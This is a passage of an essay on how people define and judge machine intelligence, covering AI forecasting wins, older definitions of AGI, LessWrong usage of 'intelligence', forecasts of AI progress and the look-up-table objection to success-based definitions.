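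Santoro and Monin found a related habit in the general public. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they had about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rate how essential 20 attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, which people think machines lack. The question was about being human, so this is only indirect evidence that people redefine intelligence.

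In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* called forecasting "yet another domain of human intelligence" where machines have overtaken people. A month earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that judgement matters less to forecasting than he used to think. He argued that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do in half an hour the analysis that would take him a week.

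De Neufville seems to have learned something about the task, though this could look like moving the goalposts. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has little reason to belittle them. A machine's success can show that a task needs less of some ability than we thought, just as chess programs showed that great chess doesn't require being able to hold a conversation.

Winning at chess is no longer much evidence of what else a machine can do, but under a success-based definition it still adds as much to a system's score as it ever did. The same can be true of other solved tasks. Researchers have a good reason to drop tests that no longer distinguish between models, but it is a mistake to treat a low score on a replacement test as a measure of everything a model can do.

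### Whether AI already meets older definitions of AGI

In a discussion on the website LessWrong after GPT-5 came out, one commenter claimed that AI had already reached what people in 2010 would have recognised as AGI, and that people had then changed the definition. Another replied that there had been no agreed definition to change, and cited what researchers had written.

In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin said that the term "artificial general intelligence" wasn't fully defined. They loosely described it as a system with reasonable self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Today's best models can solve varied problems and learn unfamiliar games, but it is hard to say how much self-understanding is reasonable. Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so no system can meet it. Nilsson wanted systems that could learn any of the thousands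 of jobs people do. AI hasn't reached that level, and Claude Fable 5.2 still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

The first commenter explained that they had used "AGI" to mean something that could play chess, talk about chess, get bored of it and change the subject to philosophy. Current models can do all of this except get bored. So the two commenters could agree about what the models can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Writing from before 2010 is better evidence of what people meant by the term than anyone's memory now, but it shows that they meant several things.

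The first commenter also pointed out that the latest models scored above 100 on IQ tests. The other replied that in 2003 a program by Sanghi and Dowe, with about 960 lines of code and a list of words, had beaten the human average on some IQ tests. That program could do nothing else. This is a strong objection to using IQ scores alone, but not to the claim that current models are general, because they can do much more than take IQ tests.

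### How people on LessWrong use the word

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, which discusses how to reason well and whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky founded it, and his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" is the closest thing it has to an official one. No published survey seems to measure whether members use the word "intelligence" that way. Posts and comments can show that a usage exists, but not how common it is.

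One commenter describes intelligence as a concept that summarizes the correlations between success in different domains, and adds that a single factor works well for humans but might not for other minds. According to the same discussion, personality may also have a general factor, which accounts for about as much of the variance as *g* does in IQ tests. Few people would conclude from this that one hidden power makes someone both friendly and punctual, which is a reason not to conclude that *g* is one hidden power either.

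An explanation of general intelligence on the site starts from the fact that humans learn a far wider variety of things than chimpanzees do, and suggests that several factors in the human brain add up to one central capability. On this view, which Ngo seems to share, success is evidence of intelligence because intelligence produces it.

"Intelligence" can also mean being quick with words and numbers. On a blog that many rationalists read, a commenter imagines a society of people with IQs below 70 and another with IQs above 130, and says that the second could decide the fate of the first. Someone else doubts that this would be as obvious if the two societies had IQs of 130 and 180. On LessWrong, a commenter is puzzled to read that some child prodigies grew up to have unhappy lives and menial jobs, and wonders why solving problems on paper didn't help them solve their own. If intelligence simply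 meant success across life's tasks, the commenter would have no reason to be puzzled, because these people would not be very intelligent.

A community that prizes verbal and mathematical skill may give it more weight when judging intelligence. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on verbal and mathematical tasks and 0.1 on everything else. Someone who gives the verbal and mathematical tasks 80% of the weight will score it 0.74, and someone who gives them 30% will score it 0.34, though both are judging by task success. Such weighting might partly explain why rationalists took language models seriously early on, but this is a guess until someone asks them what weights they use.

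Other writing from the community follows the stated definition closely. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) argued that we should have expected AI's victory over human forecasters to look like AIs making large profits on prediction markets. He describes one that reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. He is judging the AI by its results rather than by how wise it sounds. A single fortune could be luck, as he acknowledges, so expected success is better evidence than the biggest win.

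### Predicting success without seeing intelligence

Someone can expect a machine to do very well and still deny that it is intelligent. For example, people who deny that Block's look-up table is intelligent know that it will always give a sensible reply. Forecasts of AI progress therefore measure how capable people expect machines to be, not how intelligent they judge them to be.

Those forecasts have mostly been too low. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI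 published an AI's solution to one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd's evidence doesn't show that people underestimate how intelligent AI is, because a forecaster could think today's models are brilliant and still expect progress to slow down. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, participants tended to overestimate how well current AI systems would do compared with themselves.

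### Mistaken people or an incomplete definition

When people's judgements of a system don't match its expected success, the people may be wrong about how well it does. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. It also cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human. Success was what mattered when choosing whose forecasts to use, so their choice was a mistake under any definition of intelligence.

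The definition may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. Sternberg wrote in *The Concept of intelligence* (2012) that everyone has some conception of intelligence but no one knows for certain what it is. If so, both popular conceptions and formal definitions could be wrong. The look-up table is the best evidence against the success-based definition, because people who deny that it is intelligent aren't mistaken about its results. Intuitions about such cases differ, however. Vastola imagines a book that gives the best response to any situation and says that it is obviously intelligent, although he adds that real intelligence has to work within limits of space, energy and information.

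We could show people the complete results of two systems that succeed at exactly the same tasks, one by reasoning and the other from stored answers, and ask which is more intelligent. The results should correct any mistake about success without changing what people mean by "intelligent". If most people rated the systems equally, method would matter to them only as a clue to success. If most still rated the one that reasons higher, the definition would be missing part of what they mean by intelligence. We could then ask whether they would still prefer the reasoning system for a job where the tasks never change.
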